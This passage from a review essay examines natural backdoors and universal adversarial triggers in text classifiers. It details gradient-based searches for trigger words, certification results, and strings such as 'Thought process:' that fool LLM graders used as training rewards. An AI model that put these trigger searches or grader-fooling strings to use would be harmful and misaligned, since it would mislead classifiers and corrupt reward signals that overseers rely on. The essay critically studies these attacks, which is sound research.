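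Tao and colleagues' trigger in "frequency space" is fairly similar to a pixel trigger, though they present it as a new kind of natural backdoor. Its average success rate on the 20 models is 89.40%. To apply it, they convert the picture into waves of different frequencies, replace part of the result with fixed values, and convert it back. This conversion is linear, so the fixed values add the same pixel pattern to every picture. The rest of the change varies by picture, because the trigger also weakens the original waves it partly replaces.

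This third difference does not affect the evidence on sentiment classifiers, because Tao and colleagues searched the text models only for inserted words, which are changes to the input. They left other text triggers, such as paraphrases in a certain style, to future work.

### The certification test

The 2024 version adds the practical argument that most robustness certificates understate robustness when the attacker has to use the same change on every input. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a model's answer, and most methods prove this for one input at a time. For example, two images of different classes might lie on a line, each half a step from the boundary but on opposite sides. An attacker who may move each image by one step can flip either, so a certificate for single inputs covers neither. But a shift to the left flips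 only one image and a shift to the right flips only the other, so no shared shift can flip both.

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, developed the first certification method that takes this into account. They describe universal perturbations as a tool of both adversarial and backdoor attacks and therefore treat the two as one problem. When Tao and colleagues ran Zeng and Shi's code, it certified an accuracy of 66% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 41% on CIFAR-10 against small L∞ perturbations. They then generated a natural trigger for each model that changes a limited number of pixels by any amount, as patches do, and tried to certify inputs that carried it. Certified accuracy fell to 0% for both models.

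Tao and colleagues correctly conclude that a method designed for small universal perturbations does not protect against natural backdoors of this class, but this is weak evidence for a difference in kind. Certified accuracy can never be higher than ordinary accuracy on the same inputs, so a trigger that fools the model almost every time brings certified accuracy close to zero, however good the certificate is. A proof about changes of a few units per pixel also does not cover a patch that changes some pixels completely. Nor does it cover an L∞ perturbation ten times larger than the limit, which nobody would call a separate phenomenon. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* had already warned in 2020 that certified defences fail against attacks that use a different measure of size.

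Another experiment also suggests that size matters. Tao and colleagues downloaded five ImageNet models trained to resist L2 perturbations of increasing strength. In the models with weaker protection, patch triggers within the size limit still succeeded more than 70% of the time. In the most strongly protected model, the search found only a patch above the limit. The protection reduced that model's ordinary accuracy to 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for a normal model. Training against small perturbations made patch triggers harder to find, which suggests that the two are related.

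Certified guarantees remain modest even for the perturbations they cover. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) introduces a training method designed for such guarantees and reports a certified accuracy of 35.62%, compared with 1.51% for earlier training on universal perturbations.

All these tests used images. For text, brute force can give a limited guarantee because the vocabulary is finite. With 30,000 tokens and the 1,066 test reviews of Rotten Tomatoes, about 32 million classifier runs would cover every one-token trigger at a fixed position and find the worst one for that test set. Covering every two-token trigger would take nearly a trillion runs.

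### A new phenomenon or a new name?

Tao and colleagues call natural backdoors "a new attack vector". I think this is partly right for images. Filters and triggers that adapt to each picture can't be written as x + v, where the same perturbation v is added to every image x. But patches and blended patterns differ from earlier universal attacks mainly in how large a change the researcher allows.

For trigger words, I can find no difference in kind between natural backdoors and universal adversarial perturbations. Three years before the main study, Wallace and colleagues had already inserted fixed, visible triggers into text to make normally trained models predict a target label, and the 2022 version of the study lists their search among the existing methods for finding some kinds of natural text trigger. The word "backdoor" does lead researchers to compare natural triggers like "tomatoes"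 with planted ones like "cf", and to ask whether defences against planted triggers also work against natural ones, which someone thinking of adversarial examples might not ask. But the name does not change how strong a trigger word is, and the 2019 results are as much evidence about natural backdoors in sentiment classifiers as the 2022 results are.

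## How trigger words are found in a trained model

Brute force can find the best one-word trigger but not the best phrase, so a search for longer triggers needs a way to tell which words are worth trying. In most of machine learning, the gradient serves this purpose by giving the direction in which a small change to the input lowers the loss fastest.

A word can't be changed by a small amount, as a pixel can. Each word enters the classifier as an entry number in a lookup table, and no entry lies between 2,500 and 2,501, so the loss has no gradient with respect to the entry number. The loss does have a gradient with respect to the embedding that the table returns, but a slightly changed embedding usually matches no word. According to *LMSanitator* (2023), a paper on defending language models against planted backdoors, optimising embeddings directly usually either fails to converge or ends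 in invalid tokens.

One search method takes a small step in embedding space and then switches to the word with the nearest embedding. Wallace and colleagues found that this converged more slowly than the method they adopted. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The nearest-word method found "not its forefront", which left 68% of positive sentences correctly labelled, while Wallace and colleagues' method found a trigger that left only 9%. The nearest-word method probably does worse because embeddings lie far apart, so the nearest word after a small step is often still the old one.

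### Replacing one token at a time

Wallace and colleagues use the gradient to rank whole words instead of moving towards them. They choose the length of the trigger, fill it with a neutral word ("the the the") and put it in front of every text in a batch, such as a set of positive reviews. They then compute the average loss for the target label and its gradient g with respect to the embedding e of each trigger token. For any other word, with embedding e′, the loss after the swap is approximately

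L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e)·g.

This first-order approximation treats the loss as having the same slope all the way from the old word to the new one. The second term is the predicted change in the loss, so the most promising word has the lowest score. The idea comes from HotFlip, a 2018 attack by Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues that alters one text at a time. Averaging the gradient over a batch turns the method into a search for a universal trigger.

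Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current word's embedding is (0, 0), and the gradient is (0.5, −1.0). A candidate at (1, 0) scores 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1.0) = 0.5, so the loss should rise. A candidate at (0, 1) scores −1.0, and one at (−1, 1) scores −0.5 − 1.0 = −1.5. The method ranks the third candidate first because it has the lowest score.

Scoring all 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary, each with a 768-number embedding, takes about 23 million multiplications per position, fewer than BERT needs to process a single token of a review. The scores are only rough, because the gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current word, and a candidate's embedding may be far from that word's. If the loss in the example were 1.2 before the swap, the formula would predict a loss of −0.3 for the third candidate, which is impossible because cross-entropy is never negative.

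Wallace and colleagues therefore use the scores only to make a shortlist. They take the k best candidates for a position, run the classifier with each one in place and measure the actual loss on the batch. With k = 2, they would test the second and third candidates in the example, and choose the second if its actual loss were 0.4 and the third's 0.7.

The search updates the trigger one position at a time, from left to right. At each position, a beam search keeps several of the best partly updated triggers, in case the leading one does worse once later positions are updated. After the last position, the search computes new gradients and starts again from the first, repeating until the trigger stops changing.

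For sentiment, Wallace and colleagues used 20 candidate words for each position and a beam size of one, keeping only the best trigger at each step. One pass over a three-word trigger then takes about 60 runs of the classifier on the batch, while testing all 30,000 words at each position would require 90,000. Using more candidates improved the results greatly, but a wider beam made little or no difference for classification. Restarting the search from random words gave different triggers with similar losses, so each search finds one of many effective triggers for these classifiers.

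### Mixing words

The other family of methods makes the choice of word continuous, so that ordinary small gradient steps become possible. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, developed one such method to recover planted triggers. It is usually called DBS. Each trigger position holds a weighted average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary,

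v = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + α_N e_N,

where the weights α are never negative and add up to one. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, v is the embedding of a real word. The program adjusts a free number wⱼ for each word and converts these numbers into weights with the softmax function,

αⱼ = exp(wⱼ/λ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ/λ).

The number λ, called the temperature, controls how evenly the weight is spread across words. For three words with w = 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.25 gives about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003, so nearly all the weight is on the first word.

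The two families use the gradient in much the same way. Differentiating the loss with respect to wⱼ gives

∂L/∂wⱼ = (αⱼ/λ) · [(eⱼ − v)·g],

and the part in square brackets is the score from the token-replacement search, with the mixture v in place of the current word. Words with low scores gain weight, and words with high scores lose it. The difference is that a mixture moves a little towards the promising words and then recomputes the gradient, while token replacement jumps all the way to a new word on the strength of one gradient.

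### Why a mixture can succeed where no word does

A mixture with a very low loss may not correspond to any usable trigger. Shen and colleagues explain that training exposes a language model only to the vectors of real tokens, so its behaviour between them is largely undefined. For example, suppose two words have the embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the classifier gives the target label whenever both numbers exceed 0.8. Neither word meets this condition, but an equal mixture of them, (1, 1), does.

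A mixture of word vectors can score higher than every real word only because the network is nonlinear. If the classifier's score were a linear function of the inserted vector, the mixture's score would be the weighted average of its words' scores, so at least one of those words would score at least as high as the mixture.

Shen and colleagues tested a version of DBS that never lowers the temperature, using 20 clean models and 20 models with planted backdoors for each of three tasks. Their precision and recall figures imply that this version appeared to find a trigger in 13 to 15 of the 20 clean models, compared with zero or one for the full method. The spurious triggers were mostly blends that nobody could type into a review.

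Starting with a low temperature would force the search to use real words, but the search would tend to settle on a poor trigger. Once one word has almost all the weight, the factor αⱼ in the gradient is close to zero for every other word, and the factor eⱼ − v is close to zero for the chosen word. The gradient therefore nearly vanishes even if the loss is still high.

### Lowering the temperature and backing up

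DBS starts with a smooth mixture of words and checks at regular intervals whether the loss is below a set bound. If it is, DBS halves the temperature, which concentrates the weight on fewer words. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the numbers wⱼ so that the search can move away from the word it was favoring. It records a trigger only when every position has become a single word and the loss is still below the bound. Shen and colleagues searched for ten tokens at once over 200 rounds, which took about 200 seconds for a sentiment model on one graphics card.

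The search also did worse when it could not back up, missing the planted trigger in four to six of the 20 backdoored models for each task, compared with one to three for the full method.

The bound on the loss is easier to justify for planted triggers than for natural ones. Whoever plants a backdoor trains the model until the trigger gives a very low loss, so a high loss means that the search has not found the trigger yet. A clean model has not been trained to respond to a word like "tomatoes", and a natural trigger can flip 90% of reviews and still have a high average loss, as in the earlier example. If the bound is below that loss, DBS will keep moving away from the best word in the vocabulary and never record it. A search on a clean model may therefore need a higher bound.

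Shen and colleagues also report that token replacement performed worse and that its loss fluctuated from step to step. But they used one candidate per position instead of 20, which left no shortlist to check, so every error in the approximation ended up in the trigger. The comparison probably understates how well token replacement can work.

### PICCOLO

Some of the same researchers took a similar approach in *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which also looks for planted triggers. It estimates the trigger word by word rather than token by token, according to *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024). Searching over whole words prevents it from combining tokens that don't form a word, which a search over tokens can do.

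PICCOLO first converts the classifier into an equivalent form that can be differentiated end to end. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a research programme on detecting planted backdoors, describes the conversion as replacing the word-handling steps with matrix multiplications of word vectors. For example, multiplying a table by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere picks out one row, as a lookup would. PICCOLO then inserts an unknown word vector into sample sentences and adjusts it by gradient descent. According to *LMSanitator*, each entry in this vector represents how likely a word is to be part of the trigger.

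PICCOLO and DBS handle misleading results differently. DBS lowers the temperature until only real words are left. PICCOLO takes the likely words from the vector and runs a separate test on them, called word discriminativity analysis. The test checks whether the transformer's summary vector encodes the presence of a given word, and whether the output layer relies on that part of the summary. A word that only had some weight in a mixture that happened to work should fail the test.

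A method that searches over whole words can't find triggers outside its word list. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which presents a newer search method, could not test PICCOLO on the planted trigger "mb" because the string was not on PICCOLO's list. On the planted triggers that could be tested, in newer language models such as Qwen3, PICCOLO's recovery score was never higher than 4 out of 30. The limited word list matters less for natural backdoors, where the interesting triggers are mostly ordinary words.

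### Keeping sentiment words out

All these methods minimise the loss for the target label, which doesn't distinguish between a word that fools the classifier and a word that gives it a good reason to change its answer. Wallace and colleagues therefore removed every word on a published list of sentiment words from the vocabulary before starting the search.

Arockiaraj and colleagues ran the same search, evidently without the ban, and got "sucks lifeless lifeless", which left 8.6% of positive sentences correctly labelled. Song, Yu and colleagues ran it with the ban in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) and got "drown soggy timeout", which left 18.9% correctly labelled. Both used three words and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, but their classifiers and vocabularies differed, so the ten-point gap only roughly indicates how much the ban weakens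 the attack. Still, it suggests that the search doesn't depend on obvious insults.

The ban also misses opinion words that aren't on its list, and the search tends to find them. "Soggy" is a fairly common complaint about films. Song and colleagues found the trigger "vividly riveting soar" for the opposite direction, and it is plainly praise.

In their sentiment tests, Shen and colleagues include a second, clean classifier in the optimisation, instead of using a list, to ensure that the words found are neutral. This makes sense for planted triggers, since "cf" should affect only the poisoned model while "awful" affects both. For natural backdoors, it may exclude too much. If the same odd word misleads both the clean model being tested and the reference model, the search will treat it as a sentiment word and avoid it.

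Triggers found on one model can also work on another. Song and colleagues found triggers on an LSTM (an older type of network that reads a text word by word) and tried them on a BERT classifier. The triggers lowered BERT's accuracy by 14 percentage points on positive sentences and by 51 on negative ones.

### How many reviews a search needs

Both families of search need the model's weights, because computing the gradient requires working backwards through every layer. They need few labelled texts. Wallace and colleagues searched on the development set of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 872 sentences. Shen and colleagues used 20 texts per class, and Tao and colleagues 40 reviews for their film-review models.

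A trigger that works on a random sample of 20 positive reviews will probably work on thousands of others, because a weak trigger is unlikely to flip all 20 by luck. If a word flips 60% of positive reviews in general, the chance that it flips all 20 is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. Even if all 30,000 words in the vocabulary were that effective, only about one would be expected to do so. The argument is weaker for ten-word triggers, because there are many more of them to choose from, and weaker still if the search accepts a few failures. Measuring the success rate on separate reviews, as Tao and colleagues did, is therefore essential.

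*MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) showed that trigger words can be found without real texts. The method first generates artificial texts, called class impressions, by token replacement. It starts from a row of "the" and replaces words until the classifier is as confident as possible that the text belongs to a given class. One class impression for the positive class begins "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall". Singla and colleagues generated 300 class impressions for the sentiment task, then ran the usual trigger search on them instead of real reviews.

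The table compares the resulting triggers with those from a search on real sentences. The classifier is a bidirectional LSTM. Accuracy is measured on the class the trigger is meant to flip.

| Direction | Data for the search | Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative | Real sentences | worthless endurance useless | 93.6% | 9.6% |
| Positive to negative | Class impressions | useless endurance useless | 93.6% | 9.6% |
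| Negative to positive | Real sentences | kid-empowerment hickenlooper enjoyable | 80.3% | 7.9% |
| Negative to positive | Class impressions | compassionately hickenlooper gaghan | 80.3% | 8.1% |

The artificial texts worked as well as the real ones. This is plausible, because a text made up entirely of praise is harder to turn negative than an ordinary favourable review, so a trigger that works on the first should also work on the second. The positive-to-negative result is less impressive than it looks, because the trigger contains "useless" twice, even though Singla and colleagues say that they removed sentiment words from the vocabulary. Anyone could guess without a search or data that this word might make a review negative. The negative-to-positive result is better evidence, since Hickenlooper and Gaghan are the surnames of film directors and express no opinion.

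Singla and colleagues present their method as suited to attackers who have no access to training data, and they mention Google's sentiment service, which returns only scores. Their method needs gradients, so it would not work on that service directly. An attacker would have to find triggers on another model and hope they also work on Google's. On a second classifier with different embeddings, Singla and colleagues' triggers lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 32% on positive sentences and from 86.9% to 35% on negative ones.

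### Searching for fluent phrases

The trigger phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" looks out of place in a review, and a simple word-frequency check would detect it. Song and colleagues calculated that its words appear an average of 14 times each in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, compared with 6,700 times for words in ordinary sentences.

Song and colleagues therefore search only among phrases that a text generator produces. The generator, trained on a billion words of English, turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. They put the phrase in front of a batch of reviews, compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the random numbers, and change the numbers to raise the loss for the correct label. They keep the numbers close to their starting point because the generator produces poor English when the numbers move too far from it. After 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting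 points, they choose the phrase with the best combination of attack strength and fluency, using the language model GPT-2 to judge fluency.

One trigger found was "combined energy efficiency". Adding it before negative sentences made an LSTM classifier label 80% of them positive, compared with 17% without a trigger.

Song and colleagues ran Wallace and colleagues' search on the same classifier, with the same ban on sentiment words, so their experiment shows fairly well how much less effective triggers become when they have to be fluent. They also included two controls that didn't use gradients. One took the best of 256 random phrases from the generator, and the other took the best of 256 random strings of words. The table shows their accuracies converted to flip rates. Without any trigger, the classifier mislabels 11% of positive sentences and 17% of negative ones.

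| Direction and length | Fluent search | Token replacement | Best random phrase | Best random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative, 3 words | 57% | 81% | 46% | 51% |
| Positive to negative, 5 words | 74% | 89% | 50% | 53% |
| Positive to negative, 8 words | 73% | 84% | 57% | 58% |
| Negative to positive, 3 words | 80% | 91% | 33% | 67% |
| Negative to positive, 5 words | 83% | 95% | 56% | 76% |
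| Negative to positive, 8 words | 91% | 97% | 60% | 80% |

Requiring triggers to be fluent lowers the share of sentences they flip by 6 to 24 percentage points, with the largest loss for three-word triggers that turn positive sentences negative. The best of 256 random strings already flips between half and four fifths of the sentences, so much of the weakness can be found without the gradient, which adds another 17 to 36 points. The eight-word trigger from token replacement turned fewer positive sentences negative than the five-word one did. One would expect a longer trigger to do at least as well, which suggests that the search had not found the best eight-word trigger.

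Most of the loss in trigger strength comes from using only the generator's phrases, rather than from choosing the most fluent of them. When Song and colleagues chose eight-word triggers for strength alone, flip rates rose by less than one point. For one of the two directions, they also checked all 256 candidates and found almost no correlation between fluency and strength (−0.08).

The phrases are more natural than strings of unrelated words but less natural than ordinary writing. Paid raters who saw the full texts one at a time judged 44% of those with fluent triggers to be natural, compared with 23% for token replacement and 83% for untouched sentences. One eight-word trigger, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", is grammatical enough but would look odd at the start of a film review.

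Arockiaraj and colleagues build fluency into the token-replacement search. They take 100 candidates per position and keep only those that fit a common pattern of word types, such as adverb, adjective, noun. They also penalise triggers with a high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a string of words is according to GPT-2. The penalty is 0.00005 times the perplexity, which is enough to exclude complete gibberish but too small to separate a passable phrase from a good one. For example, a phrase with a perplexity of 1,000 is penalised only 0.045 more than one with a perplexity of 100.

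Their fluent triggers left 12% of negative sentences correctly labelled, compared with 9% for the ordinary search. For positive sentences, they report that the fluent triggers were more effective, leaving 4% correctly labelled compared with 9%. These results don't show that triggers can be made fluent without becoming less effective, because the search allowed sentiment words, as in "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and "wondrously radiant vitality". With such words, it is easy to write a fluent phrase that changes a classifier's answer.

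## Trigger words found in clean sentiment models

In 2019, Wallace and colleagues tested trigger words on two sentiment classifiers, using the two-label Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Both classifiers were bidirectional LSTMs, which read a sentence in both directions. One used word2vec, a fixed table of word vectors, and reached 86.4% accuracy. The other used ELMo, which computes each word's vector from its letters and context, and reached 89.6%. The researchers searched for triggers on the development sentences and measured them on the test sentences, so overfitting to the search sentences does not inflate the results.

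A search for three-word triggers against the word2vec model found "zoning tapping fiennes" and "comedy comedy blutarsky". Putting the first in front of positive sentences cut accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Putting the second in front of negative sentences cut accuracy on them from 86.6% to 23.6%. The model has only two labels, so every error assigns the opposite sentiment. None of the words in either trigger praises or criticises anything. Fiennes is an actor's surname, and Blutarsky is a character in a film comedy.

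A one-word trigger has most of the effect of a three-word trigger. In the direction from positive to negative, one word reduced accuracy to 46% and ten words reduced it to 13%. If accuracy starts at about 86%, the first word lowers it by 40 percentage points, the next two by another 17, and the remaining seven by 16. These figures may not all come from the same model, because the appendix describes the classifier in this test as using GloVe, another fixed table of word vectors. A ten-word trigger can also be about as long as the sentence it is attached to, which makes its success less surprising.

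The more accurate model, which used ELMo, has no fixed table of word vectors, so Wallace and colleagues searched for characters instead. They limited the trigger to one made-up word of four characters, drawn from the 94 letters, digits and symbols on a keyboard, which gives about 78 million possible strings. The string "u^{b" lowered accuracy on positive sentences from 89.1% to 51.5%, and "m&s~" lowered it on negative sentences from 90.1% to 52.2%.

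These two strings are the clearest evidence that a trigger doesn't need a meaning. They are also easy to filter out, since no reviewer would type them. However, the rare strings that Kurita and colleagues used, such as "cf", had no visible effect on a clean BERT model. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but it suggests that an odd string isn't enough by itself and that the search has to find particular strings the model responds to.

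### A task where one word is enough

Wallace and colleagues got much higher success rates in natural language inference, where a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They put one word in front of the second sentence. In one model, "nobody" lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.46% to 0.15%, and the model labeled 99.43% of them contradictions. "Championship" made the same model label 98.40% of entailment pairs neutral. Contradiction pairs were harder to flip. The strongest of the five words reported for them, "impress", lowered accuracy from 84.80% to 63.79%.

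A success rate of 99% is weaker evidence of a natural backdoor here than the 54% that one word achieved in the sentiment test, because the added words might also change a human reader's answer in some cases. "Nobody" is a negation, and putting it in front of a true statement can make the statement false. "Championship" adds something that the other sentence does not support, which is a reason to answer "neutral". For the sentiment test, Wallace and colleagues had banned the words most likely to change a reader's mind.

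### Downloaded transformers

Tao and colleagues moved the search to publicly available transformers, testing all 14 TextAttack classifiers for IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and AG News. They ran PICCOLO, which returned triggers of different lengths, and DBS, for which they fixed the trigger length at ten words. They chose the target label at random. For AG News, they searched for triggers that make the classifier assign every topic the target label, and for triggers that make it label one topic as another.

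The table lists the reported numerical results. ALBERT is a compact version of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer, DistilBERT is a smaller copy of BERT, and RoBERTa is a version trained for longer on more text. The last column corrects for inputs that already had the target label, assuming the classes are equally common.

| Dataset and classifiers | Search | Words in trigger | Reported success rate | Victim class flipped, at least |
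|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ALBERT | PICCOLO | 1 | 84.78% | 70% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa | PICCOLO | 4 | over 94% | 88% |
| IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes | DBS | 10 | over 80% | 60% |
| AG News, all topics to one target | PICCOLO | 2 to 6 | over 90% | 87% |
| AG News, one topic to another | PICCOLO | 2 to 6 | over 90% | 90% |
| AG News, all topics to one target | DBS | 10 | over 92% | 89% |
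| AG News, one topic to another | DBS | 10 | over 92% | 92% |

The figures in the last column are minimums, because they are calculated as if every text in the target class gets the target label. For the ALBERT model, the flip rate would be about 80% if only 89% of those texts got the target label.

The sentiment figures may not need correcting. Tao and colleagues normally count the whole test set when a trigger is meant to work on every class, and only the victim class when it is meant to work on one. They do not distinguish the two kinds of trigger when there are only two labels, but they say they evaluated the text triggers on the whole test set, which favours the correction. If they counted only the victim class, the reported rates are already flip rates and the last column understates the attack's strength.

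The correction matters less for AG News, which has four classes, and the results for single pairs of topics need no correction. The numerical evidence that short triggers control a classifier is therefore stronger for news topics than for film reviews, although the news triggers may be easier to explain, as discussed below.

A one-word trigger for IMDB reviews is also more impressive than a four-word trigger for Rotten Tomatoes reviews, despite its lower success rate, because IMDB reviews are much longer. A ten-word DBS trigger would make up a quarter of the text if added to the Rotten Tomatoes review that Tao and colleagues print.

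### How strong is "tomatoes"?

Tao and colleagues' best-known figure is hard to reconcile with their detailed results. In the introduction, they write that "tomatoes" can flip 90% of the test samples in IMDB and in Rotten Tomatoes. In the appendix, they single out the ALBERT model as very vulnerable because one word, which they do not name, reaches 84.78%. If "tomatoes" reached 90% on another IMDB model, that model would have been the better example.

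A likely explanation comes from another passage in the 2022 version, where Tao and colleagues write that natural triggers of one to three words cause "around 90%" misclassification. This is probably a rounded figure for both of their printed examples, "tomatoes" from the search on IMDB and "compelling refreshing refreshing" from the search on Rotten Tomatoes. If "tomatoes" is the ALBERT trigger, it flips between 70% and 80% of positive reviews, which is still a very large effect for one word but less than the 80% or more that a 90% success rate implies. The introduction could also mean that the same word works on both datasets, but the appendix gives no separate result for "tomatoes" on Rotten Tomatoes.

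In the printed example, the review breaks off mid-sentence at "If you", just after the trigger, probably because the classifier's input limit (128 tokens in at least one TextAttack film-review model) cuts it off there. If so, "Tomatoes" has to outweigh only the opening of the review.

PICCOLO and DBS keep the trigger at a fixed position during the search, and Tao and colleagues do not report what happens when it moves. An attacker can choose the position, so this hardly weakens the attack, but it means nobody knows whether a reviewer who mentions tomatoes in an ordinary sentence would activate the backdoor.

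Results from question answering suggest that a trigger's position can matter a great deal. Wallace and colleagues also searched for triggers that make a question-answering model select a target answer from a paragraph. When they moved a trigger for "who" questions from the front of the paragraph to the end, its success rate fell from 34.4% to 13.5%. The trigger for "why" questions became slightly more effective at the end, rising from 31.6% to 37.4%, but shuffling its words lowered its average success rate to 1.7%. The study includes no such test for sentiment.

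### All the models, or most of them?

In the main text, Tao and colleagues report triggers of at most ten words with a success rate above 80% for all 14 text models. In the appendix, they say that "most backdoors" on the film-review models meet this standard.

The two statements are compatible in the 2022 version. "Most" describes the PICCOLO results, while DBS exceeded 80% on IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes and 92% on AG News. If PICCOLO failed on a model, DBS could still supply a trigger that met the standard. In the 2024 version, Tao and colleagues kept both statements but left out the DBS results, so the appendix supports only "most", not the "all" in the main text.

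The claim about all 14 models therefore depends on ten-word triggers, at least for the film-review classifiers that PICCOLO did not break. These are the least surprising triggers in the study. They are long relative to a Rotten Tomatoes review, and the stated minimum of 80% means only that at least 60% of the victim class changed label.

The results also seem to cover only one direction per film-review dataset, because Tao and colleagues describe choosing one random target label for each. The printed examples are consistent with this, as the IMDB trigger turns positive reviews negative and the Rotten Tomatoes trigger does the opposite. A classifier can be easier to flip in one direction than the other, as Song and colleagues' LSTM was. Testing both targets on all ten models would show whether the downloaded transformers have a similar imbalance.

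### What would random words do?

A high success rate shows that a trigger works, but not that the model is especially vulnerable to those words. Any inserted word might disturb the classifier a little, and ten might disturb it a lot. The natural control is to insert the same number of random words in the same place. Neither Wallace and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues report this control for sentiment.

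Results from other studies differ. Kurita and colleagues' rare strings had no noticeable effect on a clean BERT model. In Song and colleagues' LSTM, the best of 256 random eight-word strings flipped the predictions for 58% of positive sentences and 80% of negative ones. The difference comes partly from the models but presumably mainly from choosing the best of 256 strings, since an average random string probably has little effect.

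The minimum flip rate in the DBS results, 60%, is about what Song and colleagues got from random strings without using a gradient. The actual DBS rates may be far higher, and the transformers may resist random words better than an LSTM does. But without a control on the same models, the minimum doesn't show that the search found anything unusual.

The one-word result is harder to dismiss. If random words often flipped 70% of reviews, the model would fail on ordinary text, because every review contains dozens of words unrelated to the film's quality. An ordinary word with that much influence must be rare in reviews, or rare in the position where the search put it. Still, a control that inserts each of 1,000 random words into all 1,066 Rotten Tomatoes test reviews would take only about a million runs of a small classifier. It would show whether a word like "tomatoes" is exceptional or one of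 many words that are almost as strong.

For text generation, Wallace and colleagues did run a related control. They searched for six tokens that would make GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, produce racist text. With the full trigger, 63 of 100 outputs from the smallest version contained an explicitly racist statement. With only the one token that named a group of people, 2 of 100 did, so mentioning the group was not enough to explain the effect. The equivalent control for "compelling refreshing refreshing" would be to try each of its words alone.

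### Triggers that express an opinion

The sentiment triggers that Wallace and colleagues report express little opinion because they banned sentiment words. "Comedy" names a genre rather than a judgement, and the character strings mean nothing. The triggers' success rates therefore measure how often a classifier can be misled by words that should barely affect its prediction.

Tao and colleagues don't mention removing sentiment words, and they print only two triggers for ten film-review classifiers. One is "tomatoes", which is close to neutral. The other is praise, which counts as a natural backdoor only under some definitions. They don't print the four-word triggers whose success rates exceeded 94% on Rotten Tomatoes, or any of the ten-word DBS triggers. If those triggers look like "compelling refreshing refreshing", the high success rates show that the classifiers give repeated praise too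 much weight, a real fault but one that is much easier to explain.

The same problem affects AG News. Adding "quarterback", "playoffs" and "coach" to a short business report gives some justification for the label "sports". A success rate above 90% with two to six words could come from topic words like these or from unrelated words. Tao and colleagues give no AG News triggers in their examples, so readers cannot tell which from the rate alone.

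Most of the direct evidence that a single neutral word can control a sentiment transformer comes from one example, "tomatoes". Song and colleagues' triggers provide indirect support, since they contain no listed sentiment words and transferred from an LSTM to a BERT classifier. A search run directly on BERT under the same rule would probably do at least as well. But neither the transfer result nor the LSTM results show how common one-word neutral triggers are among the classifiers people download.

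Publishing the trigger for every model would greatly help answer the question. Researchers could then report separate success rates for triggers with and without opinion words, and ask a few people to relabel a sample of the altered reviews. Neither Wallace and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues report such a human check for sentiment.

### Large language models

People now often classify sentiment by prompting a large language model instead of fine-tuning a small classifier. No research from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested short universal triggers on sentiment classification by these models, so the success rates above cannot be assumed to apply to them. The closest results come from language models used as graders.

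An LLM judge reads a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct. Developers use its verdicts as rewards when they train another model. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested general models, including Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, and models built for checking answers, on five collections of reasoning problems. They submitted ten fixed responses that contained no solution. Some were only a punctuation mark, such as a colon, and others were openings such as "Thought process:" or "Solution". The judges accepted these responses as correct in up to 80% of cases.

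This result avoids two difficulties with the sentiment figures. A colon is never a correct solution to a reasoning problem, so every acceptance is an error and the rate needs no correction for answers that already deserved the target label. A colon also isn't evidence that an answer is right, whereas "refreshing" is evidence that a review is positive. But the 80% is the highest rate among many combinations of grader, problem set and response, so it is a poor guide to the typical rate.

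Zhao and colleagues' test replaces the entire candidate answer with the trigger, whereas a sentiment trigger such as "tomatoes" has to change the model's prediction on a review full of praise. The sentiment equivalent of their test would be to submit a colon as the whole review and see whether the model answers "positive". That would reveal a poor default answer, but not that adding a colon could change the prediction on a review with a clear opinion. A test closer to the sentiment trigger would add "Thought process:" to complete but wrong solutions and count how many the grader then accepts.

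*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes auditing graders with short fixed strings before using the graders in training. The audit uses the same grader settings as the later training and gives the grader the strings word for word, so it measures the error rate that the trained model could exploit. Many of the strings state the verdict outright, including "True", the French for "it is correct", and "Final Decision: Yes" repeated five times. A grader that accepts them treats a claim of correctness as proof. These strings resemble the sentiment trigger "compelling refreshing refreshing", which consists of positive words, more closely than "tomatoes", which expresses no sentiment.

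The audit also considers how often a string would come up. For one grader, two families of strings would have earned fewer than 0.17 rewards per training step, even at 4.4%, the highest rate measured for them on hard problems, so the researchers did not train a model against that grader. This reasoning does not apply to a deliberate attack on a sentiment classifier, because an attacker who knows a trigger can put it in every review.

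It would be easy to test a language model with public weights directly for sentiment triggers. The tester would ask for a one-word label, use the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the classifier's output, and run the token-replacement search on labelled reviews, excluding opinion words. The tester would then compare flip rates on separate reviews with those for random words in the same position, a control missing from the earlier sentiment studies.

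## Whether dataset bias causes the triggers

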